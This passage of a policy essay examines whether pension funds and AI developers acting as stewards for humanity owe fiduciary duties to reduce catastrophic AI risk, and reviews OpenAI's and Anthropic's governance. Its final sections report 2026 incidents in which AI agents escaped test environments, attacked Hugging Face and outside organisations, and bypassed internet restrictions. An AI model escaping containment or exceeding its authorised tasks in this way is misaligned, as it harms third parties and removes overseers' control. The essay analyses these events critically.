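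To see how much depends on his guesses, Jones ran the model 10 million times with inputs drawn at random, including risks between 0 and 2 percent. Optimal spending averaged 8.1 percent of GDP. It was zero in about a third of the runs and at least 1 percent of GDP in 65.1 percent of them. When he allowed risks of up to 10 percent, the average rose to 20.7 percent and the share of runs with zero spending fell to 12.8 percent. These shares depend on the ranges he chose and don't measure how likely it is that spending is worthwhile. These figures come from the March 2025 version of the paper. The abstract of the later version, a chapter in *The Economics of Transformative AI*, still concludes that spending at least 1 percent of GDP a year can be justified in most cases.

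His figure for the risk is lower than many researchers' estimates. He cites a survey of more than 2,500 people who had published at leading AI venues. Their median estimate of existential risk was 5 or 10 percent, depending on the wording of the question. The weakest input is the effectiveness of spending, for which there is hardly any evidence. The $10 million value of a life is also less reliable here than usual. Agencies use it for rules on hazards such as pollution and road safety, which change each person's risk slightly, and people might put a different price on a risk that everyone dies together.

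Still, in the baseline, a fund's interest in reducing the risk falls far short of society's. Society would spend 15.8 percent of income for ten years, or about 1.6 years' income in total, to cut the risk by a third of a percentage point. A fund that counted only returns would make a one-time payment of a third of 1 percent of its portfolio for the same reduction. If the portfolio equals one year's consumption, society would pay several hundred times as much as the fund.

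### Growth, longer lives and acceptable risk

AI may also make people richer and healthier, and a society that chose not to build it because of the risk would lose those benefits. In *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023; journal publication 2024), Jones considers when people should continue the rapid progress of AI and when they should stop. He supposes that AI raises economic growth to 10 percent a year but carries a one-time risk of killing everyone, and finds that people could reasonably accept relatively large risks if AI also reduced mortality.

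A calculation with figures from his later paper shows why longer lives matter so much. If 40 remaining years are worth 180 years of consumption, each year of life is worth 4.5 years of consumption. Extra consumption adds less and less to that value. On the later paper's formula, a tenfold rise in consumption lifts the value of a year from 4.5 to 5.4, and no rise can take it above 5.5. A person offered tenfold consumption for life should therefore refuse any risk of death above about 17 percent, and unlimited consumption would raise her limit only to 18 percent. But if AI doubled her remaining years without changing her income, she could accept a risk of up to 50 percent. These limits are illustrative and ignore discounting and the growth that would happen without AI.

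Growiec and Prettner are much less willing to take the gamble. In their model, a planner acting for all humanity would often prefer not to build AI that can do all human work if she can't eliminate the risk of extinction. This result reverses only if extra consumption keeps adding to people's wellbeing without limit, and even then she would pay a great deal to reduce the risk. Jones's work on mortality offers another way to reach the opposite conclusion if AI lengthens lives, because extra years of life lose their value more slowly than extra income does. Neither model can be used to predict whether AI would improve medicine enough, and soon enough, to justify the risk.

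People of different ages would also choose differently. Suppose AI would add 40 years to everyone's life. By the same arithmetic, an 80-year-old who expects to live nine more years could accept a risk of up to about 82 percent, and a 25-year-old who expects to live 55 more could accept up to about 42 percent. If safety work delayed the medical benefits by a decade, the older person might not live to receive them. A pension fund that weighed its members' lives would have to be fair to both, as the duty of impartiality already requires with their money.

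A fund that cared only about expected returns would accept a very high risk of extinction. Suppose AI will either multiply the value of all its shares by ten or kill everyone. The fund's expected return is positive as long as the risk of extinction is below 90 percent. Few trustees would take that gamble, because they worry about large losses as well as averages. But if they count only money, they would consider extinction no worse than a market crash that wiped out the portfolio and left every member alive.

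## Whether a steward of AI for humanity owes the same duty

If a steward holds advanced AI for all humanity, the people who would die in a catastrophe are the people it serves, and it can count their deaths as losses whatever happens to share prices. Its duty to reduce catastrophic AI risk therefore looks simpler than a pension fund's. No published work appears to make this argument in full, so the version below combines ideas from trust law and from theories that treat states or whole generations as trustees for humanity.

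1. A steward must protect what it holds for its beneficiaries, with the skill and caution of a prudent person in its position.
2. An AI steward's beneficiaries are everyone.
3. An AI catastrophe would therefore fall wholly on its beneficiaries.
4. The steward can lower the risk of catastrophe at a cost worth paying.
5. The duty of care therefore requires it to do so, and the duty of loyalty forbids it to trade that safety for its own gain.

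A steward that holds advanced AI systems for humanity must do more than look after the systems, because they could kill the people they are held for. This is so even though the steward does not hold people's lives in trust. Suppose trustees own a dam for the people of a valley, and their deed requires them only to supply water. They still could not skip repairs and let the dam burst, since the flood could drown the residents.

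Suppose a delay for extra testing costs everyone 2 percent of a year's consumption. If a person's remaining life is worth 180 years of consumption, as Jones assumes for Americans, the delay is worthwhile when it cuts the risk of extinction by more than about 0.011 percentage points, or 1 in 9,000.

### Compared with a pension fund

| | Pension fund | AI steward |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the harm its beneficiaries bear | The part that falls on its members | All of it |
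| Control over the source | A few votes at companies that others run | Full control of its own systems, none over its rivals' |
| What counts as loss | Mainly money | Deaths, lost freedom and benefits that never arrive, as well as money |

A steward for humanity would count a far larger share of the harm from extinction than a pension fund does. Railpen invests for about 350,000 people. Suppose it could spend $1 billion of their money on a safety programme and valued each member's life at $1 million. The programme would have to cut the chance of extinction by 1 in 350 to be worth the cost. A steward spending the same sum on behalf of 8 billion people, at the same value per life, would need a reduction of only 1 in 8 million. Nearly all the benefit of Railpen's programme would go to people outside the fund, so Railpen would have good reason to wait for someone else to pay.

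A pension fund that wants an AI model tested for longer has to persuade the developer's board, which may answer to founders who hold most of the votes. Prudent trustees may decline to pay for a campaign that would probably fail. A steward that runs the developer can order the tests itself, so it doesn't have that excuse.

The wider definition of loss sometimes weighs against caution. If a medicine designed by AI arrives five years late, the people who die waiting for it have suffered a loss, though no company's accounts record it. A pension fund could leave out both those deaths and the deaths in a catastrophe, but a steward for humanity has to count them all.

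An investor's duty to reduce systemic risk depends on the effect on returns. Trustees must show that a disaster would damage the economy, that the damage would affect the fund's investments, and that preventing it would add more to the fund than it costs. The steward doesn't have to show any of this because the disaster would harm its beneficiaries directly. Harm to the world's farmers counts even though most of them are outside the stock market. The steward also doesn't have to discount harm at 7 percent a year, since it has not promised anyone a stock-market return.

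An AI steward may not need universal-owner theory at all. The theory gives fiduciaries with a narrow financial duty a reason to care about harm to the whole economy, and a steward for humanity already has that reason. If the steward also owns shares in an AI developer, they are more likely to weaken its commitment to its duty than to strengthen it, because a costly safety measure would lower their value. But a steward that doesn't rely on the theory loses the theory's main legal advantage, because courts know what it means to protect a pension fund's returns and have much less experience with a duty to protect humanity.

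### Who counts as a trustee for humanity

Legal scholars have argued since the 1980s that people can hold things in trust for the whole species. In *The Planetary Trust*, Weiss (1984) proposed that humanity holds the planet's natural and cultural resources in trust for all its generations, with each generation as both trustee and beneficiary. Each generation may use the planet, but it must preserve the diversity of its resources and pass the planet on in no worse condition than it received it.

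Edith Brown Weiss, a law professor at Georgetown University, was thinking mainly of pollution and lost resources. Forty years later, in *Marshalling the Planetary Trust*, she wrote that the trust should explicitly cover other threats, including nuclear weapons, biotechnology and artificial intelligence. She also described how courts have put similar ideas into practice. In 2014 India's Supreme Court allowed mining in Goa only if a trust fund was set up for future generations, and told an expert committee to find a suitable annual limit on iron ore mining.

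Weiss lists AI among the threats but doesn't work out what a trustee should do about it. Her standard suggests an answer for one kind of catastrophe, in which people permanently lose control of AI systems but remain rich. Later generations would still inherit fewer choices than the present one had, so the present generation would have failed as a trustee.

In *Sovereigns as Trustees of Humanity* (2013), the Israeli international lawyer Eyal Benvenisti places the duty on states. He writes that sovereignty used to resemble owning a large estate separated from its neighbours by rivers or deserts, but is now more like owning a small apartment in a crowded tower of two hundred families who have nowhere else to live. Universal owners are in a similar position in the market.

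Benvenisti (2013), summarizing his argument in *AJIL Symposium*, gives three grounds for the duty. First, people can't run their own lives if foreign governments make decisions that shape those lives without giving them a say. Second, governments must respect everyone's equal moral worth, so they have to justify treating foreigners differently. Third, a state that keeps part of the earth for its own people owes everyone else an explanation, because the earth belongs to all. The duties he derives are modest. States may still put their citizens first, but they must consider foreigners' interests, give them a voice, and accommodate them when the state loses nothing by doing so. In a catastrophe, states may have to accept some loss.

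The first ground fits AI well. A company in California may release a system that endangers a farmer in Nigeria, who has no vote in California and no shares in the company. But Benvenisti writes about states, so his theory most directly supports a duty on the government that could regulate the company. Extending the duty to the company requires the further premise that power over other people's lives creates the duty, whoever holds that power.

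Criddle and Fox-Decent (2016) argue in *Fiduciaries of Humanity* that states are fiduciaries of humanity, and that a state has authority to govern only if it meets obligations such as protecting its people's human rights. By analogy, an AI steward that recklessly endangered people would lose its claim to hold the technology for them. International politics often falls short of the book's ideal. In a review of the book, Tamrat (2017) points to states' pursuit of their own interests and to increasingly fragmented decision-making.

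The International Court of Justice used similar language in its 2025 advisory opinion on climate change, describing present generations as "trustees of humanity" who must preserve dignified living conditions and pass them on. States must take this idea into account when they carry out their existing obligations, but it can't override or go beyond the law. The international law blog Völkerrechtsblog notes that the principle creates no obligations of its own. In *Trustees of Humanity*, Benvenisti (2026) nevertheless sees the opinion as support for his theory, because the court rejected the view that a state's responsibilities are purely domestic.

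The opinion is about states and greenhouse gases, so it doesn't impose a duty on a company or foundation that controls AI. At most, it gives governments a reason to interpret their existing duties with future generations in mind. A private steward's own promise to serve humanity is a stronger basis for its duty than anything in international law.

### Bostrom's plan for worldwide shareholders

Another way to give people a stake in AI is to let them buy shares in the companies that develop it. In *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI*, Bostrom (2025) proposes that ordinary companies develop artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI with roughly the full range of human intellectual abilities. People, pension funds and governments around the world would own the shares. The host country, probably the United States, would set safety rules and could block dangerous products, but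 would promise not to seize the companies.

Nick Bostrom, a philosopher known for his work on the dangers of advanced AI, considers versions with one leading company and with several. He thinks the present arrangement roughly resembles the version with several. Investors can already buy shares in Alphabet and Meta, for example, although a few insiders hold the controlling stakes.

Under the plan, too, shareholders' voting power could differ greatly from their ownership. Bostrom gives an example with three classes of shares, carrying 1, 10 and 1,000 votes each. Anyone in the world might be able to buy the one-vote shares, while the other two classes might be limited to citizens of countries that accept a framework for responsible AI, with some of the 1,000-vote shares reserved for founders and other key parties. If a company issued 1 billion one-vote shares and 1 million 1,000-vote shares,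 the holders of the 1,000-vote shares would own about 0.1 percent of the company and cast half the votes.

Bostrom mainly compares his plan with a project run by the American government, which would exclude non-Americans, 95.8 percent of the world's population, from ownership. He measures the inequality of each with the Gini coefficient, which runs from 0, when everyone has the same amount, to 1, when one person has everything. The government project would score about 0.96 even if all Americans had an equal stake. World share ownership scores perhaps 0.90 to 0.92, so by this measure his plan is fairer but still very far from equal. A steward that gave every person the same claim would score 0. Bostrom accepts that more inclusive arrangements are imaginable, such as a project run by the United Nations, but he doubts that the people who now hold power would agree to them.

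The shareholders would not necessarily be universal owners. Someone who put all her savings into one AI company would be close to the opposite, because she would bear the full cost of any precaution and have no other holdings for it to protect. Even a diversified fund might become less cautious. If the plan persuaded it to raise its AI holdings from 10 to 35 percent of its portfolio, a safety measure that lowered the value of AI companies would have to remove three and a half times as much risk to be worth its cost to the fund.

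The answer changes if one company comes to do most of the world's work. Each share in it would then be a stake in nearly the whole economy. Its shareholders would still have no financial reason to protect people who owned no shares, unless the company needed those people as customers or workers.

Investors who own all the leading developers have a better reason to be cautious. Bostrom suggests such holdings as protection against the possibility that one developer becomes a monopolist. An investor with equal stakes in five developers would also gain little from seeing one overtake another, so she could oppose a race that made all five less careful. Critics of common ownership worry that it weakens competition in this way among airlines. Among AI developers, weaker competition might save lives, though an agreement among shareholders to slow the developers could still break competition law.

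Bostrom also expects an AGI company to pay more attention than most to what its shareholders want besides profit, because its products could affect them so deeply. One thing they want is not to be killed by the company's AI. But many people own shares through funds, whose managers cast the votes. Bostrom notes that three managers control about a quarter of the votes in the S&P 500, and compares them to elected representatives. The comparison is weak where safety is concerned, because voters elect representatives to look after all their interests, whereas savers hire fund managers to look after their money. Even if a billion people owned shares in AI developers through funds, there could be nobody voting those shares to protect their lives.

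### If restraint hands the lead to a rival

A steward controls only its own AI. If it slows down to make its systems safer, a less careful developer may overtake it, and its beneficiaries may end up in more danger. Bostrom makes a similar point about profit, noting that if a company refuses to develop a harmful product, a competitor may develop it instead. The leader also has less time to pause when competitors are close behind.

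The table shows how much the overall risk depends on the size of the lead. The percentages are invented, and the steward and one rival are the only developers in this example. The overall risk is the average of the two developers' risks, weighted by each one's chance of leading.

| Choice | Chance that the steward leads | Risk if it leads | Risk if the rival leads | Overall risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
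| No delay | 60% | 4% | 8% | 5.6% |
| Delay that costs a little of the lead | 50% | 2% | 8% | 5.0% |
| Delay that costs more | 40% | 2% | 8% | 5.6% |
| Delay that costs most of it | 30% | 2% | 8% | 6.2% |
| Rule that halves the risk from both | 60% | 2% | 4% | 2.8% |

So a delay that halves the steward's own risk can help, make no difference or do harm. It does harm only because the rival is more dangerous. If the rival's risk were also 4 percent, even the longest delay would lower the overall risk, from 4 percent to 3.4 percent. Each developer has a motive to believe its rivals are reckless, since the belief gives it a reason to do what it would profit from anyway. A loyal steward would want someone without a stake in the race to check that belief.

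Many precautions also do little or nothing to reduce an AI steward's lead. Better protection against theft may even preserve it, because a rival could catch up by stealing a model. Benvenisti thinks a state's minimal duties hold whether or not other states reciprocate, though a state may consider their conduct in deciding how to act. An AI steward should likewise take precautions that barely reduce its lead, whatever its rivals do, and judge the others by their likely effect on the race.

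In this example, the shared rule does far more good than any delay the steward could impose on itself. Bostrom mentions a more drastic remedy, in which a government licenses only one developer. That would give the developer time to be careful, but everyone would then depend on a single company and the government that chose it.

### What delay does to the old and the sick

Beneficiaries would disagree about how fast to develop AI. A woman with incurable cancer may want AI researchers to hurry, because a cure next year would save her but one in ten years would come too late. Her healthy grandson has more years to lose in a catastrophe, and his future children can't express a preference.

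The duty of impartiality covers such conflicts. Gaba (2003), in *We Do Not Hold the Earth in Trust*, explains that this duty leaves American trustees wide discretion over how to divide the benefits. Trustees must also put the property to productive use, and leaving it idle usually breaches the duty of prudence. An AI steward that permanently locked away a safe and useful system could face the same complaint.

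Suppose that about 60 million of the world's 8 billion people die each year, and that AI medicine would prevent a tenth of those deaths. A year's delay would then result in 6 million more deaths. If every life counts equally, a delay that lowers the risk of extinction by more than 0.075 percentage points is justified. But most of the people the medicine would save are old. If they would gain ten years on average, and the average person would lose forty to extinction, the threshold falls to about 0.019 points. It falls further if the steward counts people not yet born. However, if AI could greatly lengthen everyone's life, Jones's work implies that people might reasonably accept much larger risks to get it sooner.

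A steward therefore has to count the harm that delay does, but the objection doesn't defeat the duty. The woman with cancer and her grandson would both die in a catastrophe, and both gain from any precaution that causes no delay. A steward can sometimes serve both by releasing a well-tested drug-design system while holding back a more capable one that nobody yet knows how to control. When it can't serve both, impartiality rules out ignoring either of them but still leaves a fair trustee a range of choices.

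### Stewards whom nobody appointed

A trust normally begins when a settlor hands over property and says what it is for. Gaba, an American law professor, argues that the planetary trust has no settlor and therefore no purpose from which to derive a trustee's duties. Moral obligations alone don't create a trust. Gaba believes he has them to his dog, but he doesn't hold his assets in trust for it. If someone first decides what we owe to future people and then calls it a trust, the label adds nothing to the argument.

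This is a serious problem for a theory about the whole planet, but less so for an organisation whose founders wrote that it would develop AI for the benefit of humanity. They have done much of what a settlor does by naming a purpose and beneficiaries. The objection remains serious for a developer that made no such promise. Its duty not to endanger people would have to come from ordinary morality, regulation or an argument like Benvenisti's.

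A deeper worry is that nobody gave the founders the right to act for humanity. People have often used the language of trusteeship to take power over others. In *Empire and the Political Economy of Fiduciary Law*, Seth Davis recounts how the Dakota writer and activist Zitkala-Ša spent five weeks investigating Oklahoma's probate system in the 1920s. She and her co-authors found "legalized plunder" of land and wealth from members of Native nations, and fiduciary law was central to it.

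The best reply to the objection that nobody appointed the steward is that this weakens its claim to authority but doesn't remove its duties. English law imposes a trustee's duties on people who take it upon themselves to act as trustees, even if nobody appointed them. Otherwise they could escape those duties by pointing out that they had no right to the job.

Benvenisti answers the colonial worry similarly, saying that his version of trusteeship limits what powerful states may do and gives foreigners a voice in those states' decisions, without licensing any state to intervene in another's affairs. Criddle and Fox-Decent (2018) pair the fiduciary standard with a ban on unilateralism and call the two complementary. Such a ban would presumably stop one party from imposing its terms on the rest. A steward may therefore cite its duty to humanity as a reason to test its systems or accept inspection,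 but not as a reason why it alone should decide humanity's future.

### Beneficiaries too many to name

Davis had earlier attacked the idea that politicians and officials are fiduciaries, in *The False Promise of Fiduciary Government* (2014). He argued partly that, unlike a private trustee, they don't serve a discrete class of beneficiaries. If a trustee for two sisters gives their money to a friend, his disloyalty is easy to see. An official who acts for millions can defend almost any decision by pointing to somebody who gains from it. *Against Fiduciary Constitutionalism*, which builds on Davis's work, rejects a related theory of the American constitution as "bad fiduciary law and bad constitutional law". A steward for 8 billion people, and perhaps for their descendants, would have an even less definite class to serve.

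Gaba explains that charitable trusts need no identifiable beneficiaries, may last indefinitely, and answer to public officials instead of to the people they help. The trustees of a famine-relief trust can therefore breach their duties even though nobody could list the hungry in advance. A definite class of beneficiaries doesn't guarantee protection either, since landowners in Oklahoma lost their land even though everyone knew who they were.

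The vagueness of the class also matters less for some decisions than for others. The term "humanity" gives a steward little guidance in choosing between cheap medicine for poor countries and faster research for rich ones. But a steward choosing between a lower and a higher chance that everyone dies doesn't need to know who the beneficiaries are. Many decisions fall in between. Strict surveillance might make extinction less likely and dictatorship more likely, and people who agreed about both probabilities could still disagree about whether to adopt it.

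*Fiduciary Political Theory* offers a more exact test. Fiduciary norms require people to deliberate in certain ways, act for the right reasons, and seek out new information about their beneficiaries' interests, so they don't fit areas of public law where any of these demands would be out of place. The demands suit an AI steward better than a legislature. A small board can record what it considered before releasing a system, and an outsider can read the record and judge whether the board based its decision on safety or money. An outsider couldn't do this for several hundred legislators who each had their own reasons.

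### Probabilities in dispute

Researchers' estimates of the risk differ so widely that a steward could find support for almost any policy. Even in Jones's model alone, the best policy is heavy spending under some assumptions and no spending under others. A trustee can hardly breach a duty of care by choosing one respectable estimate over another.

The disagreement matters much less when a precaution costs little. Suppose a measure would halve the risk of extinction and cost everyone 2 percent of a year's consumption. Using Jones's value of life, the measure is worthwhile if the risk is above about 0.02 percent, so someone who puts the risk at 0.1 percent and someone who puts it at 10 percent should both support it. At a cost of half a year's consumption, it is worthwhile only if the risk is above about 0.56 percent, so the first person should oppose it and the second should support it.

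They may also disagree about how much the measure would reduce the risk. If the cheaper measure removes only a hundredth of the risk, it is worthwhile only when the risk is above 1.1 percent. This disagreement is the more damaging form of the objection because hardly anyone has good evidence on how well safety spending works.

Environmental law partly answers this with a principle from the Rio Declaration of 1992, which the International Court of Justice quoted in its climate opinion. Under that principle, governments should not use a lack of full scientific certainty as a reason to postpone cost-effective measures when there is a threat of serious or irreversible damage. A steward who followed it could not wait for proof, but would still have to decide which measures are cost-effective. A patient waiting for a new medicine could also claim to face irreversible damage.

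A prudent fiduciary who doesn't know the probabilities has a duty to find out more. Trustees who suspected a crack in the valley's dam would have to pay for an inspection even if engineers disagreed about the crack, and keep the water low in the meantime if that did the valley little harm. For AI, this means testing systems for dangerous abilities before release, paying for research into which safeguards work, and letting people who disagree with the steward examine the results.

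### What the steward owes

The claim that the steward owes care to everyone holds for a body that has promised to use AI for humanity. For a developer that has made no such promise, it remains a moral argument with little legal support. If everyone is a beneficiary, the beneficiaries would bear all the harm from a catastrophe. The claim that the steward can lower the risk without giving up too much is plausible for precautions that require little sacrifice and don't help a more dangerous rival, but uncertain for long delays.

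The steward therefore has an unconditional duty to weigh catastrophic risk, which includes looking for better evidence. It has a duty to reduce the risk when a precaution is within its control and the benefits clearly outweigh the drawbacks. When a precaution would work only if rivals took it too, the steward has a duty to seek rules that bind both the steward and its rivals. It can't guarantee that governments will adopt such rules, so it owes only an honest effort to secure them.

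The ban on trading safety for private gain is the most robust part of the argument because it doesn't depend on an estimate of the risk. A steward that cancels a safety test to meet a fundraising deadline is disloyal whether the chance of disaster is 10 percent or 0.1 percent. Its directors may reply that the money will pay for more safety research later. That could be true, but they benefit from believing it, so they shouldn't decide alone.

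An AI steward has a broader duty than a universal owner such as a pension fund, which may ignore a danger that wouldn't reduce its returns. But both can find that restraint by one party achieves little unless others are bound as well. A steward's response to that problem is a good test of its sincerity. If it says its rivals prevent it from slowing down, and then lobbies against a workable law that would slow them all equally, it must have another reason for not slowing down.

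## What AI stewards have promised, and who can hold them to it

OpenAI's 2018 Charter claims the role of steward in the language of trust law: "Our primary fiduciary duty is to humanity." It also commits the company to use any influence it gains over AGI for the benefit of all, and to minimise conflicts of interest among its employees and investors. Anthropic's promise is more guarded. According to its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed before selling shares to the public, its legal purpose is to develop advanced AI responsibly for the long-term benefit of humanity, but its directors must balance that purpose against shareholders' financial interests.

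### The terms OpenAI accepted

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit corporation in Delaware. In 2024 it planned a restructuring that would have ended the nonprofit's oversight of the business. The attorneys general of Delaware and California pressed for a different plan, and in October 2025 they agreed not to oppose the revised one. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, appoints and can remove the directors of OpenAI Group, the public benefit corporation that runs the business.

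The most important condition requires OpenAI's directors to consider only the mission, not shareholders' financial interests, when they deal with safety and security (Delaware Department of Justice, *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization*, 2025). For those decisions, the condition reverses the ordinary rule that the Delaware court applied to Meta's directors.

If three more months of testing would cost OpenAI $10 billion in sales, its directors could not count that loss as a reason to skip the tests. They could still count the patients whom an earlier release might help, because OpenAI's mission is to benefit everyone. The condition therefore comes close to the duty of loyal stewards, who ignore private gain but weigh all the gains and losses of the people they serve.

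The condition doesn't define what counts as a safety issue, and many decisions affect both safety and revenue. If directors treat a release date or an order for more chips as an ordinary business matter, they may consider profits. An outsider would have to know how the board classified the decision before accusing it of violating the condition.

The Foundation also has a Safety and Security Committee, which can halt the release of a model even if the company's risk thresholds would allow it. The committee's chair sits on the Foundation's board but not on the company's. The California Department of Justice's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) states that the Foundation's directors owe fiduciary duties to the nonprofit, its mission and its "public beneficiaries". The Foundation must give California's attorney general 21 days' notice before it consents to a change in the company's control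 or mission. A court in San Francisco would settle disputes over the memorandum.

Critics doubt that the Foundation will use these powers against a company run by most of the same people. Only two of its 11 directors serve on the nonprofit board alone, according to *OpenAI Report Card*, a critical review published a year after the agreement. One of the two, the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano, joined in September 2026, about six weeks before the deadline for appointing a second such director. The other nine must supervise decisions that they help make at the company. The memorandum requires annual training for directors who serve on both boards, but training can't remove that conflict of interest.

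OpenAI also dropped the word "safely" from its mission statement in a tax filing released in November 2025, as Ebrahim noted in *Does AI Serve Society or Shareholders*. The omission matters less because the agreement keeps the mission in the nonprofit's certificate of incorporation, and Delaware's account of that mission still includes safe development. OpenAI's newer statement of principles is also weaker in tone. It replaces many of the Charter's commitments with suggestions for the whole industry, according to index.vn's *OpenAI updates guiding principles with three key changes since the 2018 version*. But the memorandum requires the company to publish the Charter and describes the Charter's principles as those the company will use to carry out the mission.

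Not For Private Gain's *November Update* credits the final terms with keeping the Charter and requiring a majority of independent directors. It also records one large loss, that the nonprofit Foundation will no longer govern AGI itself once it is built. The Foundation would then have to act through its power over the company's board.

### What Musk's lawsuit left undecided

Elon Musk, who helped found and fund OpenAI and now owns a competitor, sued the company in 2024. He argued that its leaders had enriched themselves by turning a charity into a business, and he wanted them removed. In May 2026 an advisory jury took less than two hours to find that he had sued too late, and the judge accepted the verdict and dismissed his claims. One antitrust question remained open, according to SFist's *Federal Jury and Judge Side With OpenAI, Dismissing Elon Musk's Case* (2026).

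The Decoder's *Elon Musk appeals $134 billion OpenAI loss* (2026) reports that the jury answered only the verdict form's questions about timing. So the case didn't decide whether OpenAI had betrayed its charitable purpose, or what a fiduciary duty to humanity would require of its directors. Musk said he would appeal.

The time limit for suing was three years for breach of charitable trust and two for unjust enrichment, according to The Free Press Journal's *'The Judge & Jury Never Actually Ruled On The Merits'*. Such limits work less well against a steward that loosens one commitment each year than against a trustee who steals money on a particular day, because each change may look too small to justify a lawsuit until it is too late to challenge the first.

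### Anthropic's trust and its founders

Anthropic is a public benefit corporation. Its *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* explains that directors of such a corporation may weigh the public interest, but that the legal form alone doesn't make them directly accountable for doing so. Anthropic therefore created the Long-Term Benefit Trust to protect its purpose, with five trustees who have no financial stake in the company.

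*Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023) says that the trust is legally a "purpose trust", which exists to achieve an aim and has no named beneficiaries. This avoids having to list 8 billion beneficiaries, but it also means that nobody can go to court claiming to be a beneficiary as a member of humanity.

The trust has the right to elect four of the seven directors. It chooses three of them freely, but the fourth needs the consent of a board committee that the founders are expected to control, according to Head Topics' *Anthropic IPO Filings Detail Governance Structure and Public Benefit Trust*. KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?* reports that Daniela Amodei, the company's president and a founder, sits on the committee. If the trustees and the founders disagreed about dismissing the chief executive, the trustees might be able to count on only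 three of the seven votes.

They could also lose the trust's powers altogether. For years outsiders couldn't tell how easily shareholders could overrule the trust. AI Lab Watch's *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* raised this doubt when the company had not published the terms. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the filing as letting the founders overrule the trust if the employees side with them. Public shareholders can't do so alone, so the trust is much better protected from investors who want faster profits than from the people who run the company.

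This should change as the founders leave. According to International Business Times' *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns of Uninsurable Catastrophic AI Incident*, a 450-day transition begins if the entity that holds the founders' votes has fewer than three of them in it for 90 days in a row, and the founders' special share and the employees' special shares disappear when the transition ends. The trust would then be much stronger. But if the greatest danger comes within the next few years, the founders will probably still be in charge.

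### Promises to stop

OpenAI and Anthropic have both said when they would hold back, and their conditions point in different directions.

In its Charter, OpenAI promises that if a safety-conscious project with good values comes close to building AGI first, it will stop competing with that project and help it. A typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance that the other project succeeds within two years. This would end a race without requiring the leader to slow down, and it would give the leader time to test its systems. But OpenAI decides whether a rival deserves its help, and it has strong commercial reasons to find fault with the candidates.

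Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy sets out the safeguards the company intends to have as its models become more capable. The version that took effect in February 2026 dropped an earlier pledge to pause development if those safeguards were inadequate. Under the new policy, Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026).

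The change is defensible because the old pledge did not account for the danger of letting a more reckless rival take the lead. But if two developers are level and both follow the new rule, neither will pause, although everyone might be safer if both did. The rule therefore gives the least protection when the race is closest. Anthropic also judges the size of its own lead, and it can keep working if it concludes that it has none.

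The two promises would fit together if both companies kept them and trusted each other. OpenAI would stop when Anthropic was about to succeed, which would give Anthropic the lead it needed to pause. The companies are unlikely to trust each other that much. WGCU recounts that Anthropic's founders left OpenAI because they worried it was not on a path to develop AI safely.

### What the companies did in 2026

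In July 2026 OpenAI's agents escaped from a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) explains that OpenAI then paused for two weeks some of the training that prepares its newest models for release, and held back its largest planned training run until 28 August. On 20 September an agent in another training run got around a restriction on internet access and consulted an outside chatbot. OpenAI stopped that run and paused other training and testing in which its most capable models used tools, according to the Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026).

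Anthropic's models also broke into outside organisations during badly configured tests. The company reported in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it had halted external cybersecurity evaluations and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks.

These pauses made other people safer while they lasted, because an agent that isn't running can't attack anyone. But they are weak evidence of loyalty to humanity, because a company that cared only about lawsuits and its reputation would also stop after its software had broken into somebody else's computers. OpenAI's second pause also suggests that the repairs made during the first were incomplete. The pauses do weaken the excuse that competition prevents companies from stopping, since these two close competitors both found they could stop for a few weeks.

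OpenAI's decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra probably cost it more. Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported in September that the company had dropped a public release planned for October because the model didn't reliably stay within its authorised tasks in internal tests. The decision protected customers from a model that might have exceeded their instructions. But the attack on Hugging Face happened during pre-release testing, so keeping a model from the public doesn't reduce the danger it poses inside the company.

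None of these steps lowered the risk from other developers. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, addressed that problem in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026). He proposed that companies let independent evaluators work inside them, that the industry coordinate its pace, and that governments cooperate worldwide. Anthropic committed to admitting evaluators whatever its rivals did. Sam Altman promised OpenAI would do the same, and Musk posted "Dario is right", according to ANI's *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development* (2026). Mark Zuckerberg implied that an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary and pointed out that Meta had delayed one of its own models over safety.

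The promise to accept inside evaluators is the year's best example of one company's restraint spreading to another. Evaluators can find dangerous faults the company has missed or would prefer to ignore, but they can't stop a release unless someone gives them that power. Mowshowitz concludes from the filing that Anthropic will accept evaluators but won't slow down alone. If so, Anthropic still has to work for a rule that also binds its rivals, and an essay only begins that work.

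On 29 September the heads or senior executives of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed an accord at the White House. It commits them to "robust internal controls", but CBS News' *California attorney general subpoenas OpenAI over incidents involving its AI models* describes it as voluntary. A binding accord among so many competitors could have solved the problem of acting alone. Because this one is voluntary, a company that doubts its rivals will keep their word has the same reason to race as before.

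### Who can go to court

A member of an American private pension plan can sue the people who run the plan without anyone's permission, as Bryan Spence did, if the member has a real financial stake in the result.

Humanity has to rely on public officials to enforce OpenAI's mission. Under Delaware law, the attorney general represents a nonprofit's beneficiaries, who in OpenAI's case are "all of humanity", according to the Delaware Department of Justice. People everywhere therefore depend on an official whom only Delaware voters elect. The attorneys general of Delaware and California have reserved the right to go to court if OpenAI breaks its conditions, according to Obsolete's *The End of OpenAI's Nonprofit Era*.

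California has already sued, though apparently on other grounds. Attorney General Rob Bonta opened an investigation after the attack on Hugging Face and sent OpenAI a subpoena (California Department of Justice, *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI*, 2026). He sued both the Foundation and the company on 16 November. The opening of the California Department of Justice's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the state's public nuisance and unfair competition laws. Bonta alleges that OpenAI removed safeguards from models it was testing, missed signs that agents had already escaped, and learned of the attack days later from Hugging Face.

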